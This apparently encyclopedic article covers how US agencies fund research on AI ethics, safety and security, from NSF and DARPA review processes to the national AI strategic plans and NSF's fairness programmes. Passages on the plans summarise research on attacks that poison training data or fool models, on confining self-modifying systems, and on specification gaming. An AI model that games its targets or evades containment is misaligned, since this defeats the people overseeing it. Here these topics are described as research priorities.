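# US federal funding of research on AI ethics, law, safety and security

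## How federal money reaches research on AI ethics and safety

The United States government funds research on artificial intelligence (AI) at universities, at companies and in its own laboratories. Much of this work aims to make AI systems more capable, but some researchers study how AI affects people and institutions, and others try to make AI systems fail less often, resist attack or stay under human control. White House plans have listed these other aims as separate federal research goals since 2016. No single agency controls the money, and differences in how agencies choose projects strongly influence which AI questions researchers get to work on.

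In January 2025 the National Institute of Justice, the research office of the Justice Department, offered grants for research evaluating AI in the criminal justice system. Such research examines what happens when police or courts rely on an AI system, without changing the system itself. The institute also required applicants to identify the risks that their own use of AI posed to safety and people's rights, as Bateyko and Levy (2025) note in *One Bad NOFO?*, their study of federal grant notices.

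*Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* is a project at Augusta University to develop ways of checking whether a system that learns from data will avoid hazards such as collisions with cars, bicycles and pedestrians. The checks give both a yes-or-no verdict and a numerical measure of safety.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US military's agency for high-risk research. In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, a former manager there recalls proposing a platform on which AI would help with scientific modelling and data analysis, then running a couple of small pilots and finally a large programme. Such a programme succeeds if a machine can do work it could not do before.

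Research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of a technology includes the criminal justice studies. Safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing harm through error, misbehaviour or loss of human control. Security research is meant to protect AI systems from people who attack, deceive or tamper with them. Capability research is meant to make AI systems do more tasks or do them better.

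ELSI, safety and security research overlap. If a face-recognition tool picks out the wrong person, one researcher may study the wrongful arrests that follow, another the error rate, and a third how someone could cause the error on purpose. A single award can cover more than one of these areas. CPS-VO's *Towards Non-Conservative Learning-Aided Robustness for Cyber-Physical Safety and Security* describes a Northeastern University project on the safety and security of software-controlled machines.

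The line between safety and capability research is also blurred, and funders have tried several tests for drawing it. In *Towards Safety-Critical Real-Time Systems with Learning Components*, for example, researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology promise to guarantee that an AI-driven system will respond in time, but also to improve performance and reduce energy use.

### The agencies

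The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports research in nearly every field of science and engineering, mostly at universities, and runs no laboratories of its own. In a fact sheet, *Artificial Intelligence and American Innovation*, NSF says it provides roughly 25% of federal support for AI research at US colleges and universities. Its web page about AI, now titled *Super Intelligence* because of a September 2026 executive order on the government's terminology, lists AI's economic and societal implications among the subjects it funds. NSF chooses projects by peer review, in which experts judge proposals in their own field.

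DARPA's programme managers set technical goals, and the agency pays outside teams to reach them within a fixed term. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which took its method from DARPA, does much the same for the intelligence agencies.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and standards, and its own scientists do much of the research. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main federal funder of medical research. Panels of outside scientists score the proposals it receives, and advisory councils then review them. NIH also runs large laboratories of its own. The Department of Energy funds research on energy, physics and nuclear weapons. It also uses expert review, but much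 of its money goes to its national laboratories, nearly all of them run by contractors. Research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) got its name from the genome project that NIH and the Energy Department shared.

### From Congress to an agency's budget

An agency needs both legal authority to make awards and money from Congress. The authority usually comes from the law that set up the agency. NSF's founding law directs it to promote the progress of science and to advance health, prosperity and defence, which is broad enough to cover almost any question about AI.

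Congress funds research year by year. On 3 April 2026 NSF sent Congress its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), for the fiscal year that began on 1 October. The request has a handful of accounts, including Research and Related Activities, but none for AI, which NSF classes as an "NSF-wide investment" that cuts across its divisions. In practice Congress votes a sum for research in general, and agency officials then make most of the decisions about how to spend it, including how much goes to AI and how much of the AI money goes to safety or social effects. Congress can limit their choices with a set-aside, a share of a budget that must go to one purpose.

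The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft 2027 bill for commerce, justice and science, which also funds NSF and NIST, shows how an appropriation works. It would give the International Trade Administration $590 million, keep $102 million of that available until 30 September 2028, and set aside at least $16.4 million for enforcing trade duties in cases involving China. Appropriations for research work the same way.

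Congress can pass spending bills after the fiscal year has begun. By 24 November 2026, nearly two months into fiscal year 2027, the House had passed three of the twelve regular bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A stopgap law, called a continuing resolution, was keeping agencies near their 2026 funding levels until 11 December. House appropriators backed a 20% cut for NSF, while the Senate draft contained a modest increase, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*.

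A stopgap generally bars agencies from starting programmes unless Congress grants an exception, so it affects new fields most. Existing AI safety programmes can continue, but an agency that planned its first one for this year probably has to wait. Even after a funding bill is signed, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, must make the funds available before agencies can award them, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026).

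After a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, NSF told its staff in the memo *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025) to commit as much of its 2026 money as possible by 30 September 2026. The agency had fewer employees than before and a backlog of proposals, so it shortened its review procedures.

### Solicitation and review

Once an agency knows roughly what it can spend, it publishes a solicitation, a call for proposals that sets out its scope and how reviewers will judge applications. Grant-making agencies outside defence usually call this a notice of funding opportunity, which must describe the programme, the review criteria, the funding restrictions and who may apply.

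The wording of a solicitation affects which safety research can be funded. In its solicitation for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a programme with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, NSF told applicants that safety "requires more than improving accuracy, efficiency, and scalability". Proposals had to address extreme events and monitoring for unsafe behaviour, so one that offered only a more accurate system was outside the call.

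It is usually too late to add conditions to a grant after it has been awarded. Bateyko and Levy give the example of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which in 2023 paid for security cameras to reduce crime in public housing. Some local officials then used the cameras, with facial recognition, to track their own tenants. Nothing in the grant forbade this, so the department could not object and could only ban automated surveillance in later grants.

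Agencies seldom use this power over AI. Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 notices from 2009 to 2024, excluding those from defence and intelligence agencies, and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged its use. Only nine grant programmes had review criteria or conditions specific to AI. Their keyword search could miss relevant notices that used other words, but the gap is wide enough that such omissions would hardly affect the conclusion.

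An agency can also ask for something in a funding notice without rewarding it. When NIST offered money for laser-made maps of building interiors, it expected applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely, but it left laser safety out of the review criteria, so applicants had to guess how much it counted. The same can happen when an agency asks applicants to consider the ethics of an AI project in the notice's description but gives ethics no weight in the scoring.

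At NSF, a programme officer, who is a scientist or engineer on the agency's staff, sends proposals to outside experts, reads their reviews and recommends an award or a refusal to a division director. This can take up to six months, according to NSF's *Merit Review Process*. For years, by NSF's account, proposals usually had three to ten outside reviewers. In December 2025 the agency lowered its minimum from three reviews to two, and *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) allows NSF staff to supply one of them. The memo to staff describes internal review as a fallback for the rare case where two outside reviews fail to arrive.

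That is thin cover for a project that spans computer science and law, say, where two reviewers may each understand half of it.

### Awards and results

With a grant, the agency gives money to a researcher's institution for work that serves a public purpose, and has little involvement in the work itself. A cooperative agreement is similar, except that agency staff take a substantial part in the work, for instance by giving technical help or monitoring it more closely. A contract is a purchase in which the government specifies what it wants and the contractor must deliver it. Someone studying how AI affects tenants will generally want a grant, because it leaves room to follow an unexpected finding. An agency that needs a test for a particular weapon system has good reason to prefer a contract.

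NSF relies mainly on grants. DARPA's guide to soliciting proposals (DARPA, 2023) allows grants, contracts and cooperative agreements, as well as "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the normal purchasing rules.

NSF has told its officers to prefer standard grants, which commit the whole sum at the start, over continuing grants, which depend on money from later years. This better protects researchers from future budget cuts, but each award uses more of the current year's budget, so the same appropriation pays for fewer projects.

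Agencies also fund research without holding a competition. When NIST scientists study how to measure errors in AI systems, their managers assign the work and the agency pays their salaries, without a solicitation or an outside panel. This is quick and keeps expertise inside government, but the work depends on staff numbers and on what the agency's leaders want. National laboratories and federally funded research centres work largely on government money but are not ordinary agency offices. DARPA treats them separately from universities and companies because limits apply to their competing for awards.

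The research mostly produces papers, software and data. NSF used to let grantees keep a paper behind a journal's paywall for 12 months, but for awards from 22 January 2026 they must deposit it in a public repository on publication, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*. They must also share the supporting data at the same time. DARPA supports open publication of fundamental research, but it can also issue classified solicitations, whose results may never become public.

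Publication is a better check on the work than the agencies' own follow-up. Bateyko and Levy cite research showing that grant-makers look harder for fraud than for poor performance and rarely take money back when a grantee drifts from the stated goal.

### Why a panel and a programme manager choose different work

At NSF, a university researcher usually thinks of a study and submits a proposal that fits a solicitation. Reviewers then judge it on Intellectual Merit, roughly what it would add to knowledge, and Broader Impacts, what it would do for society. The National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, reported in *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) that 61% of agency staff surveyed said they put more weight on Intellectual Merit. Of those surveyed, 96% thought it was clear how to assess that criterion, while little more than half thought so for Broader Impacts. An applicant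 who wants to study AI's social effects therefore has to persuade specialists that the method is sound, however important the subject.

DARPA's *Program Managers* traces every success of the agency to a programme manager's idea. Candidates for the job pitch a programme at their interview, although the former manager in the Statecraft interview estimates that nine times out of ten they end up running a modified version or something else entirely. DARPA then uses eight questions, called the Heilmeier Catechism after a former director, to judge whether each programme is worth the risk. They include what the team is trying to do, how it is done today and how anyone will know whether it worked.

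Proposals come next, and DARPA judges them on scientific merit, contribution to its mission and whether the costs are realistic. Reviewers must be government employees, though outside specialists may comment on only the parts of a proposal within their expertise. The manager leads the review, reads every proposal to the programme and decides which to recommend, using the evaluations and the manager's "own independent judgment". The director of the technical office goes over the recommendations, and a manager on loan from a university must leave that university's proposals to a colleague. The manager still has wide discretion. According to RPI's *DARPA Reviewing*, an undated teaching slide, reviewers sort proposals into selectable and not selectable, and the manager funds some of the selectable ones depending on the budget and the programme's needs.

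To make an image-recognition system harder for an enemy to fool, a DARPA manager could set a target for how often it must withstand attack, pay several teams to try competing defences, and pay another team to break them. The manager could also reject an excellent proposal because it repeats a defence that another team is already trying. An NSF panel considers proposals more or less one at a time, without such a plan, so it is likely to fund a less coordinated set of projects, including ideas that no manager would have thought to request.

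Whether a project fits DARPA's mission matters as much as the method. Research on fooling military sensors clearly fits, but a study of AI's effect on tenants or defendants fits only at a stretch, if at all, however good it is. DARPA managers typically serve less than five years, and Ranka, in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, puts yearly turnover at about a fifth. A question that takes a decade to answer, such as whether AI changes how far people trust the courts, is therefore a poor fit for a programme with a fixed term and milestones. A common complaint about review panels is that reviewers apply the standards of existing fields, and that a proposal that divides them tends to lose to one that nobody objects to. Early safety research was vulnerable to this because few established specialists could review it.

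The difference between NSF and DARPA is one of degree. NSF also chooses topics itself when it writes a solicitation, such as the one for safe learning systems, and its reviewers advise but do not decide. Since December 2025, its programme officers may recommend an award without a panel discussion if the individual reviews support it, which gives them some of the freedom a DARPA manager has. Senior officials have gained power too. Under an executive order on grant oversight, NSF's Chief Science Officer must approve even conference grants of up to $200,000, which no longer need outside review. In July 2026, NSF proposed having senior leaders review funding recommendations and allowing itself to end awards because of "changes in priorities", as Cobb (2026) reported in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*. It is unclear who those leaders will be, because NSF has no confirmed director and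 AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reports that the acting head will leave at the end of the year.

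## The genome project's model, and the laws and plans that name these fields

Officials and reviewers choose AI projects within priorities that Congress and the White House set. The precedent for research on ethics and social effects is the Human Genome Project, in which NIH, the Energy Department and foreign partners sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Congress reserved a share of NIH's genome money for research on its ethical and social effects. It has since written ethics and safety into laws on AI and on science generally, without reserving any money for them.

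### The genome project's set-aside

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, took charge of NIH's genome effort in October 1988 and immediately said that some of its money should go to studying the project's ethical and social consequences. Geneticists expected to have tests for inherited diseases years before they had treatments. People could learn of a risk that no doctor could reduce, and an insurer or employer who saw the result might deny them coverage or a job.

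The resulting ELSI programme began in 1990 with about 3% of NIH's genome budget. NIH soon raised the share to 5%, while the Energy Department ran a smaller programme at about 3%. The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 made 5% the legal minimum for NIH, unless the head of the genome centre certifies that too few proposals on ethical issues are good enough to pass review.

Under the set-aside, a lawyer studying genetic privacy competed with other people studying the effects of genetics. In an open competition, the lawyer would have had to outscore laboratories mapping chromosomes, probably before a panel of mostly geneticists. The programme's budget also rose with the genome budget, so its supporters did not have to argue for an increase every year.

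Some early grants paid for studies of testing for cystic fibrosis, a serious lung disease that a child can inherit from two healthy parents who each carry the faulty gene. Researchers offered the test to people who might be carriers, then recorded how many accepted, what they understood and whether the result worried them. In 1997 an NIH panel drew on this kind of evidence when it recommended offering the test to couples planning a pregnancy or seeking prenatal tests.

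The main criticism was that such cases were rare. In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations complained that the programme had no reliable way to turn research into policy, and called for an independent body to do so. Grants went to scholars who picked their own questions and wrote for journals in their own fields, and nobody had the job of drawing recommendations from the results. The agencies had a working group of outside advisers, but its staff and money came from the officials it advised.

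Defenders of the programme reply that its role was to pay for evidence and train people, not to act as a policy commission, and that this work could take many years to affect a law. Their best example is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. Members of Congress introduced the first such bill in 1995, and scholars with ELSI grants spent much of the next 13 years studying genetic discrimination and people's fear of it.

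The defence is partly fair, but patient groups and geneticists also campaigned for that law, so it is hard to tell how much the research contributed. The defence also makes failure difficult to detect, because supporters can count any later law on the subject as a delayed success.

A 5% rule would be harder to apply to AI. The genome project had its own budget, so officials could work out 5% of it. AI has no such budget, even within NSF. Before Congress could reserve a share, someone would have to decide which projects count as AI, and an agency could shrink its obligation by classifying fewer projects as AI.

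### What Congress told agencies to study

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. It set up a coordinating office in the White House and required a national strategic plan for AI. The plan must cover how agencies will support research on ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security and bias questions. The Act also gives separate instructions to several agencies.

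NSF is to fund research on AI systems, including fields that help make them "trustworthy". It also had to report to Congress on whether applicants should submit a statement about the ethics or risks of their research. NIST is to support technical standards, including ways to test AI systems and their training data for bias. It also had to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that describes what makes a system trustworthy, in terms such as safety, security, privacy, fairness and explainability. The Energy Department's list looks most like a safety research programme, covering work on explaining what algorithms do, finding and reducing bias, and making systems safe and robust, which includes verifying and controlling them.

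The Act authorises $868 million for NSF's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising to about $1.06 billion in 2025, and $64 million for NIST, rising to about $94 million. An authorisation allows Congress to provide money later, and Congress often provides less. The Act has no set-aside for ethics or safety. A 5% set-aside like the genome project's would have reserved about $43 million of NSF's 2021 figure for ELSI research. Without one, NSF can comply by funding almost any mix of projects, as long as some deal with trustworthiness.

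In Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress gave NSF 24 months to require applicants in every field to address ethical and societal considerations. An applicant may describe foreseeable risks to society, such as a product that could cause serious harm, and how technical or social measures could reduce them. NSF must consider these statements when it judges the proposal. Congress also directed NSF to award competitive grants for research on the social effects of the work it funds and on ways to prevent harm.

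This requirement reaches people whom an ELSI programme misses. A computer scientist who would never apply for an ethics grant has to think about misuse at least once before starting work. But the director of NSF decides how much the answers count, which could be very little. NSF asked for public comments on the section in November 2023, partly because it had to explain what counts as a foreseeable risk, which is hard for mathematicians to judge because their results may find a use decades later. The section sets no minimum funding for the new grants, so they compete with everything else NSF does.

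### Three national plans

The White House plans go into more detail than either law. The National Science and Technology Council, a body of senior officials that coordinates science policy across agencies, published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) under President Obama. It revised the plan under President Trump in 2019 and again under President Biden, in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). In all three versions, Strategy 3 covers ethical, legal and societal implications, and Strategy 4 covers safety and security.

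| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 3 | Fairness, transparency and accountability by design; building ethical AI; architectures for ethical AI | The same, plus a call for more work on technical mechanisms such as explainability | Building values into design; reducing social risks, including through governance; using AI on social problems; AI's wider effects |
| Strategy 4 | Explainability; trust; verification and validation; attacks; long-term safety | The same, plus more on attacks, containment and ways to measure safety | Building safe AI; securing AI |
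| Long-term risk | Four research tasks for systems that rewrite themselves | The same four | Names existential risk, without specific research tasks |

In 2016 the council justified the government's role by predicting that companies would invest more in AI but neglect some research whose benefits they could not keep for themselves.

Its Strategy 3 was largely about engineering. The National Science and Technology Council wanted systems that could reason about ethics and whose decisions people could inspect for bias. It also asked how far designers could build justice and fairness into a system. One proposal was to have a separate program monitor the system and judge whether each planned action was legal and ethical. Others were to restrict the system's actions with logical rules, or to abandon machine ethics and apply ordinary safety engineering. Researchers might also train systems on difficult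 moral cases that people had already judged.

The council said the subject needed lawyers, economists and psychologists, but most of its research questions were for computer scientists. It left AI's effect on jobs to the president's economic advisers. The section therefore covered only part of what the genome programme had meant by ELSI research. Someone studying how landlords' automated screening tools affect tenants, for example, would have found little in it to cite.

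The 2019 plan reprinted the 2016 text and added an update above it. Nearly 50 people and organisations had sent comments, and none had asked to remove a strategy. But the summary of Strategy 3 became narrower. The 2016 summary called for understanding AI's implications and for designing systems to match ethical and legal goals. The 2019 summary called for systems that deal with ethical, legal and societal concerns "through technical mechanisms". The update asked computer scientists to work closely with social scientists, lawyers and philosophers, but on building the systems rather than on understanding AI's implications.

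For the 2023 plan, the council replaced most of Strategy 3. It dropped research on machines that reason about ethics and added questions about institutions, such as how a hospital or an employer changes when it adopts AI, who is then accountable for a mistake, and how the public could take part in decisions about AI. The council suggested studying whether review boards, like those that approve medical experiments, could steer researchers away from AI projects with likely harms and no clear benefit. It also added questions about how AI affects safety and well-being at work, as well as how many jobs it replaces.

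The council kept a technical side to Strategy 3 and in places connected it to the social side. It pointed out that well-known mathematical definitions of bias conflict. Suppose a court uses a score to predict which defendants will be arrested again, and one group has a higher rearrest rate than another. Unless the predictions are perfect, the same score cannot indicate the same chance of rearrest in both groups while the rates of false alarms and misses are also equal. No algorithm can remove this conflict, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more in that court. The council wanted research on how institutions should make that choice.

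Equity also became a main theme. The council asked for research on communities that training data leave out and on making useful AI affordable, since its benefits would be uneven if only wealthy hospitals could buy it. It also warned against using technology on problems it cannot solve. These passages made the 2023 version the closest of the three to the genome project's idea of ELSI research, and the most closely tied to one administration's politics.

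### Safety and security in the plans

In 2016, Strategy 4 opened with reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. They work in surroundings too varied to test completely, they may keep learning after release, people respond to them unpredictably, and designers can give them goals that differ from the ones they meant. The research it called for included better verification, which checks a system against its formal specification, and validation, which checks whether it meets the user's needs. It also included explanations that doctors could use to justify a diagnosis, and defences against people who tamper with training data or wear disguises that fool face recognition.

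In the last part of the section, which was unusual for a government document of the time, the council wrote that AI systems might one day make large changes to their own software. To keep such systems safe, it called for research on systems that check their own behaviour against their designers' original goals, and on ways to confine a system while people evaluate it. It also called for research on how a system could infer what its users value, and how to give it values that it could not later rewrite. The works it cited included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities.

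In its 2019 update, the National Science and Technology Council kept all of this and added more about attacks. The council wrote that it had become clearer how people could make AI systems "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". In the first case, an attacker alters an image or other input so that the system misreads it. In the second, the attacker corrupts the training data, and in the third, infers private information in that data from the system's answers. The council admitted that technical solutions "remain elusive" and asked for defences that are mathematically guaranteed to work against whole classes of attacker.

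The 2023 plan was the first to define safety, as preventing a system from producing new harm, and security, as monitoring its integrity. The definitions drew on a National Academies workshop. The council reduced the five lines of research to two and asked how much testing is enough before release when a system can give different answers to the same question and nobody can fully explain it. It wanted methods that would work on very large models, and wider access to those models for researchers outside the biggest companies. It also raised the risk from the small set of software tools on which most AI developers depend, since an attacker who compromised one could reach many systems.

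Explainability was the first research topic under Strategy 4 until it moved to Strategy 3 in 2023. The council argued that a technically correct explanation is of little use to someone who cannot understand it, and that making explanations understandable requires research on communication. The move makes it harder to compare the plans or add up spending under them, because the same project on explaining a neural network could have counted as safety research in 2022 and as ELSI research a year later.

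The council also changed its treatment of long-term risk in 2023. It wrote of "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do a very wide range of tasks, which might come about through systems that modify themselves. It also mentioned specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical target without doing the task. But it dropped the four research tasks from 2016 and replaced them only with a remark that the risks were hard to quantify and needed more research. An NSF programme officer who wanted to fund work on confining a self-modifying system would have found more support in the 2016 text, although the 2023 text makes the danger sound greater.

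### What a plan can make an agency do

A plan cannot make an agency fund anything. An agency that ignores Strategy 4 by funding no safety research breaks no rule and cannot lose money for it. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council said it was not defining research agendas for individual agencies, which could pursue the plan's objectives as their missions, legal powers and budgets allowed. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, repeated the point in his letter introducing the 2019 plan, but added that the plan gave "an expectation for the overall portfolio".

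A programme officer who proposes a solicitation on AI safety can cite a federal plan when superiors ask why the agency should pay for it, and officials can cite the plan in budget requests. The White House science office and the president's budget office send agencies a yearly memo on research priorities, and the one for fiscal year 2024 included trustworthy AI. Instructions tied to the budget probably influence agency heads more than a plan's list of research questions does.

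The agencies also help write the plans, so the text partly reflects what they already intend to do. Officials from NSF and IARPA led the task force behind the 2016 plan, and DARPA had a member on it. Of the 27 named members of the 2023 plan's writing team, ten worked at NIST, one at NSF and none at DARPA or IARPA.

A plan's effect is hard to measure. In 2019 the council listed programmes that agencies had started since the first plan, among them DARPA's project on explainable AI. But DARPA had published the project's call for proposals in August 2016, two months before the plan came out. The IARPA and DARPA security programmes on the list date from late 2018 and early 2019, so the plan could have influenced them, but the council gave no evidence that it did. The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, is a useful record of agencies'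 AI work in areas that fit their own missions, but it does not show what they would have done without a plan.

The Act of 2020 requires the strategic plan to include metrics for judging agencies. The council's 2023 list covered total investment in AI research, spending on education, scholarships, the number of programmes that agencies share, the number of test facilities, and the use of a planned national computing resource. Most of the more than 60 responses to the council's call for comments had mentioned Strategy 3 or Strategy 4, but the list had no measure of ELSI or safety research, so an agency could do well on every measure without funding either. The council said it might revise the list.

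### The search for a successor

On 29 April 2025 the White House science office, by then directed by Kratsios, invited advice on rewriting the 2023 plan and gave people a month to reply. The office wanted a plan for the next three to five years that would keep the United States ahead in AI. It asked where government should pay for research because companies have too little reason to, which was much the same case for federal funding as in 2016. Earlier in the year it had separately asked what a general AI Action Plan should contain and had received more than 10,000 comments.

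The AI Action Plan of July 2025 described the new research plan as forthcoming and named AI interpretability, control and robustness as priorities for it. These priorities would keep much of Strategy 4 and bring back something like the 2016 interest in controlling advanced systems. The new plan does not appear to have come out. The Act of 2020 requires an update at least every three years, and the last one is dated May 2023.

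## Grants for research on ethical, legal and social questions

Congress has never reserved money for research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of AI, so funding has come from programmes that agencies chose to start, most of them small and some now closed. Agencies either run competitions for separate projects on ethics, law or social effects, or require technical researchers to consider the effects of their own work. A separate project gives specialists the time and money to study a problem, whereas applicants for technical projects may write only a paragraph about these effects.

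### Fairness in AI

In spring 2019 NSF and Amazon promised up to $10 million each over three years for research on fairness in AI, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. The programme held three competitions. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* counts 21 projects funded in the first two, and NSF added 13 in 2022 with combined funding of up to $9.5 million. Adding up the grants in NSF's award database gives a total that is far too low, because the agency lists only its own portion of each budget.

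For the last competition, with a deadline in August 2021, NSF invited proposals of $600,000 to $1 million for up to three years. Eligible work included ways to detect bias in a system already in use, designs that people can interpret more easily, and proofs that certain fairness criteria cannot all hold at once. Every project had to include new computer science, a trial in a real system and an evaluation plan. The lead researcher needed expertise in computer science, so a law professor with no computing background could join but not lead a project on due process, which NSF named among the difficulties that AI raises.

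One of the more original projects was about crowd audits, in which many people install a browser extension that records how an online system treats them. Researchers can then pool the records and look for discrimination that no single user could detect, because each user sees only their own results.

Galen Harrison, Blase Ur and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied the conflict, described in the 2023 national plan, between mathematical definitions of fairness. For *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), they recruited 502 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for paid online tasks, and showed each of them two models for deciding which defendants get bail. One model treated Black and white defendants equally on one measure and unequally on a second, and the other model did the reverse. The measures were accuracy,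 the rate of false positives (defendants the model would keep in jail unnecessarily), the share of people who got bail, and whether the model took race into account.

Participants slightly preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, though a fair number strongly preferred equal accuracy. Even when most participants judged a model fair and unbiased, they did not agree that it should replace a human judge. According to Brookings, COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, is about equally accurate for both groups but produces more false positives for Black defendants. The experiment does not show which measure a court should use, since online workers with nothing at stake are a poor stand-in for defendants or victims. But the disagreement among participants suggests that designers cannot simply ask the public which definition is right.

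Among the projects on legal problems, one at the University of Pittsburgh aimed to make legal documents understandable to people without legal training. NSF (2021) listed it under access to justice. *ArgLegalSumm* (2022), by two of the project's researchers, Mohamed Elaraby and Diane Litman, used 1,049 Canadian court decisions and summaries of them written by experts. Annotators had labelled the sentences that state the issue, the court's reasons and its conclusion. With these sentences marked in the text, language models wrote summaries closer to the experts' than strong existing methods did. However, the test measured overlap in wording, and lay readers may find an expert's summary as hard to follow as the decision itself. A separate trial would be needed to find out whether they understood more.

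A 2022 grant to Bowling Green State University, which aims to make the risk scores used by juvenile courts easier to explain, bears more directly on due process. People are entitled to contest the evidence against them, and a score that nobody can explain is hard to contest. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a COMPAS score at sentencing although the company behind it kept its method secret, as long as the judges received warnings about the score's limits and did not let it decide the sentence. Computer scientists can make such scores more transparent, but whether the constitution should require transparency is a question for legal scholars, and the programme's rules left little room for a project on that question alone.

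### The dispute over Amazon's part

Amazon was an awkward partner because it sold the kind of system the researchers would be studying. VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research* described two tests of Rekognition, the company's image-analysis service. In one, MIT researchers found that it could not reliably tell the sex of people with darker skin in some conditions, which Amazon disputed. In the other, the American Civil Liberties Union used it to compare members of Congress with 25,000 police photographs, and it wrongly matched 28 members.

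Nicholas Weber, then an assistant professor at the University of Washington, complained to VentureBeat that Amazon was using the prestige of NSF's peer review. Amazon would also pay its share through its own agreement with each university, which left researchers unsure what obligations they would have to the company. Weber thought Amazon should give the money directly to NSF.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued more broadly in *Nature* that companies should not have the power to frame research on how their own systems affect society (excerpted in Berkman Klein Center, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, 2019). He wanted public money for independent research, and he wanted governments to make companies share enough data for outsiders to hold them to account.

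NSF responded by keeping Amazon out of the selection. The company could not join or observe the reviews, and it saw no proposals. NSF gave it only summary figures, such as how many proposals had received each rating, and then the winners' names and budgets so that it could pay its share. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the grantees agreed, and NSF did not share the progress reports it received. The agency also argued that working with companies was useful because they could quickly apply the results if researchers built their questions around real data and systems.

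These safeguards largely address the worry that Amazon would pick friendly researchers. None of the grantees Brookings' author contacted reported concerns about the selection. However, grantees have little reason to criticise a funder, and Brookings discloses that it takes donations from both NSF and Amazon.

Amazon got some rights over the work. It could require its own reports, calls and site visits, and each winner had to give both funders a free licence to any inventions. Winners also had to license their software under permissive open-source terms, which let any company, including Amazon's competitors, use the code in a closed product. NSF did not allow licences that require such a company to publish its own changes, unless both funders agreed to an exception.

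Benkler's complaint was about who sets the questions, so keeping Amazon away from the reviews does not answer it. NSF published the call in both names and said the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". A researcher who suspected that a welfare office should not use AI to look for fraud at all would have had to apply to a programme with the opposite aim. NSF could have written the same sentence without Amazon, since a science agency also wants people to use the research it funds. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the wording was Amazon's, which is a fair reason to distrust the arrangement even if the company behaved well.

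The programme ended after its third competition. Todd Leen, one of the NSF officials who ran it, told Brookings that fairness research would continue within the agency's general computer science programmes. This change ended the question of Amazon's influence but made the spending harder to trace, because general programmes have no separate budget line for fairness.

### Ethical research and responsible design

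NSF's Ethical and Responsible Research programme, created in 2019, funds research on how scientists in every field behave, rather than on AI ethics in particular. Its researchers ask, for example, what good mentoring looks like or how to treat a community that takes part in a study. In *Ethical and Responsible Research* (2024), NSF offered $5.4 million for 10 to 15 awards. Most projects could receive up to $400,000 over three years, and partnerships between organisations could receive up to $700,000 over four.

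One of several questions in that call is how the use of AI changes authorship, data management and researchers' duties to the public. A team could study whether biologists should disclose that an AI system drafted their paper, but a study of how an AI system affects hospital patients would generally fall outside the programme. Counting the programme's whole budget as ELSI research on AI would therefore overstate the total several times over.

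NSF opened the Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) program in January 2024 with $16 million and five philanthropic partners: Siegel Family Endowment, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, Pivotal Ventures, the Ford Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Universities, companies, charities, tribal nations and some local government offices could apply, and projects did not have to be led by a computer scientist. NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies* (2024) invited work on how communities can govern a technology as it changes, on audits and codes of conduct, and on training. The first competition covered AI, biotechnology and disaster prevention.

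NSF later announced more than $18 million for 44 teams. Of these, 21 received planning grants of up to $300,000, nine received up to $75,000 to run a workshop, and 14 received up to $1.5 million over three years for full projects. NSF can make a separate award to each university in a collaboration, so the 44 awards cover 37 projects. The 14 awards for full projects cover eight projects, and four of those awards went to one study on giving people a say in how developers protect the privacy of AI training data. Of the 37 projects, 20 mention AI in their titles.

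Those 20 projects vary widely. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, planned to work on speech systems that handle stuttering badly, together with people who stutter. A Georgetown team planned a way to measure what AI tools do when government agencies adopt them, and the research institute Data & Society planned to assess AI's environmental effects with the people affected. Other projects on the list concern phosphorus pollution and alternatives to sewers. ReDDDoT was an ethics programme for technology in general, and a little over half of its projects were about AI.

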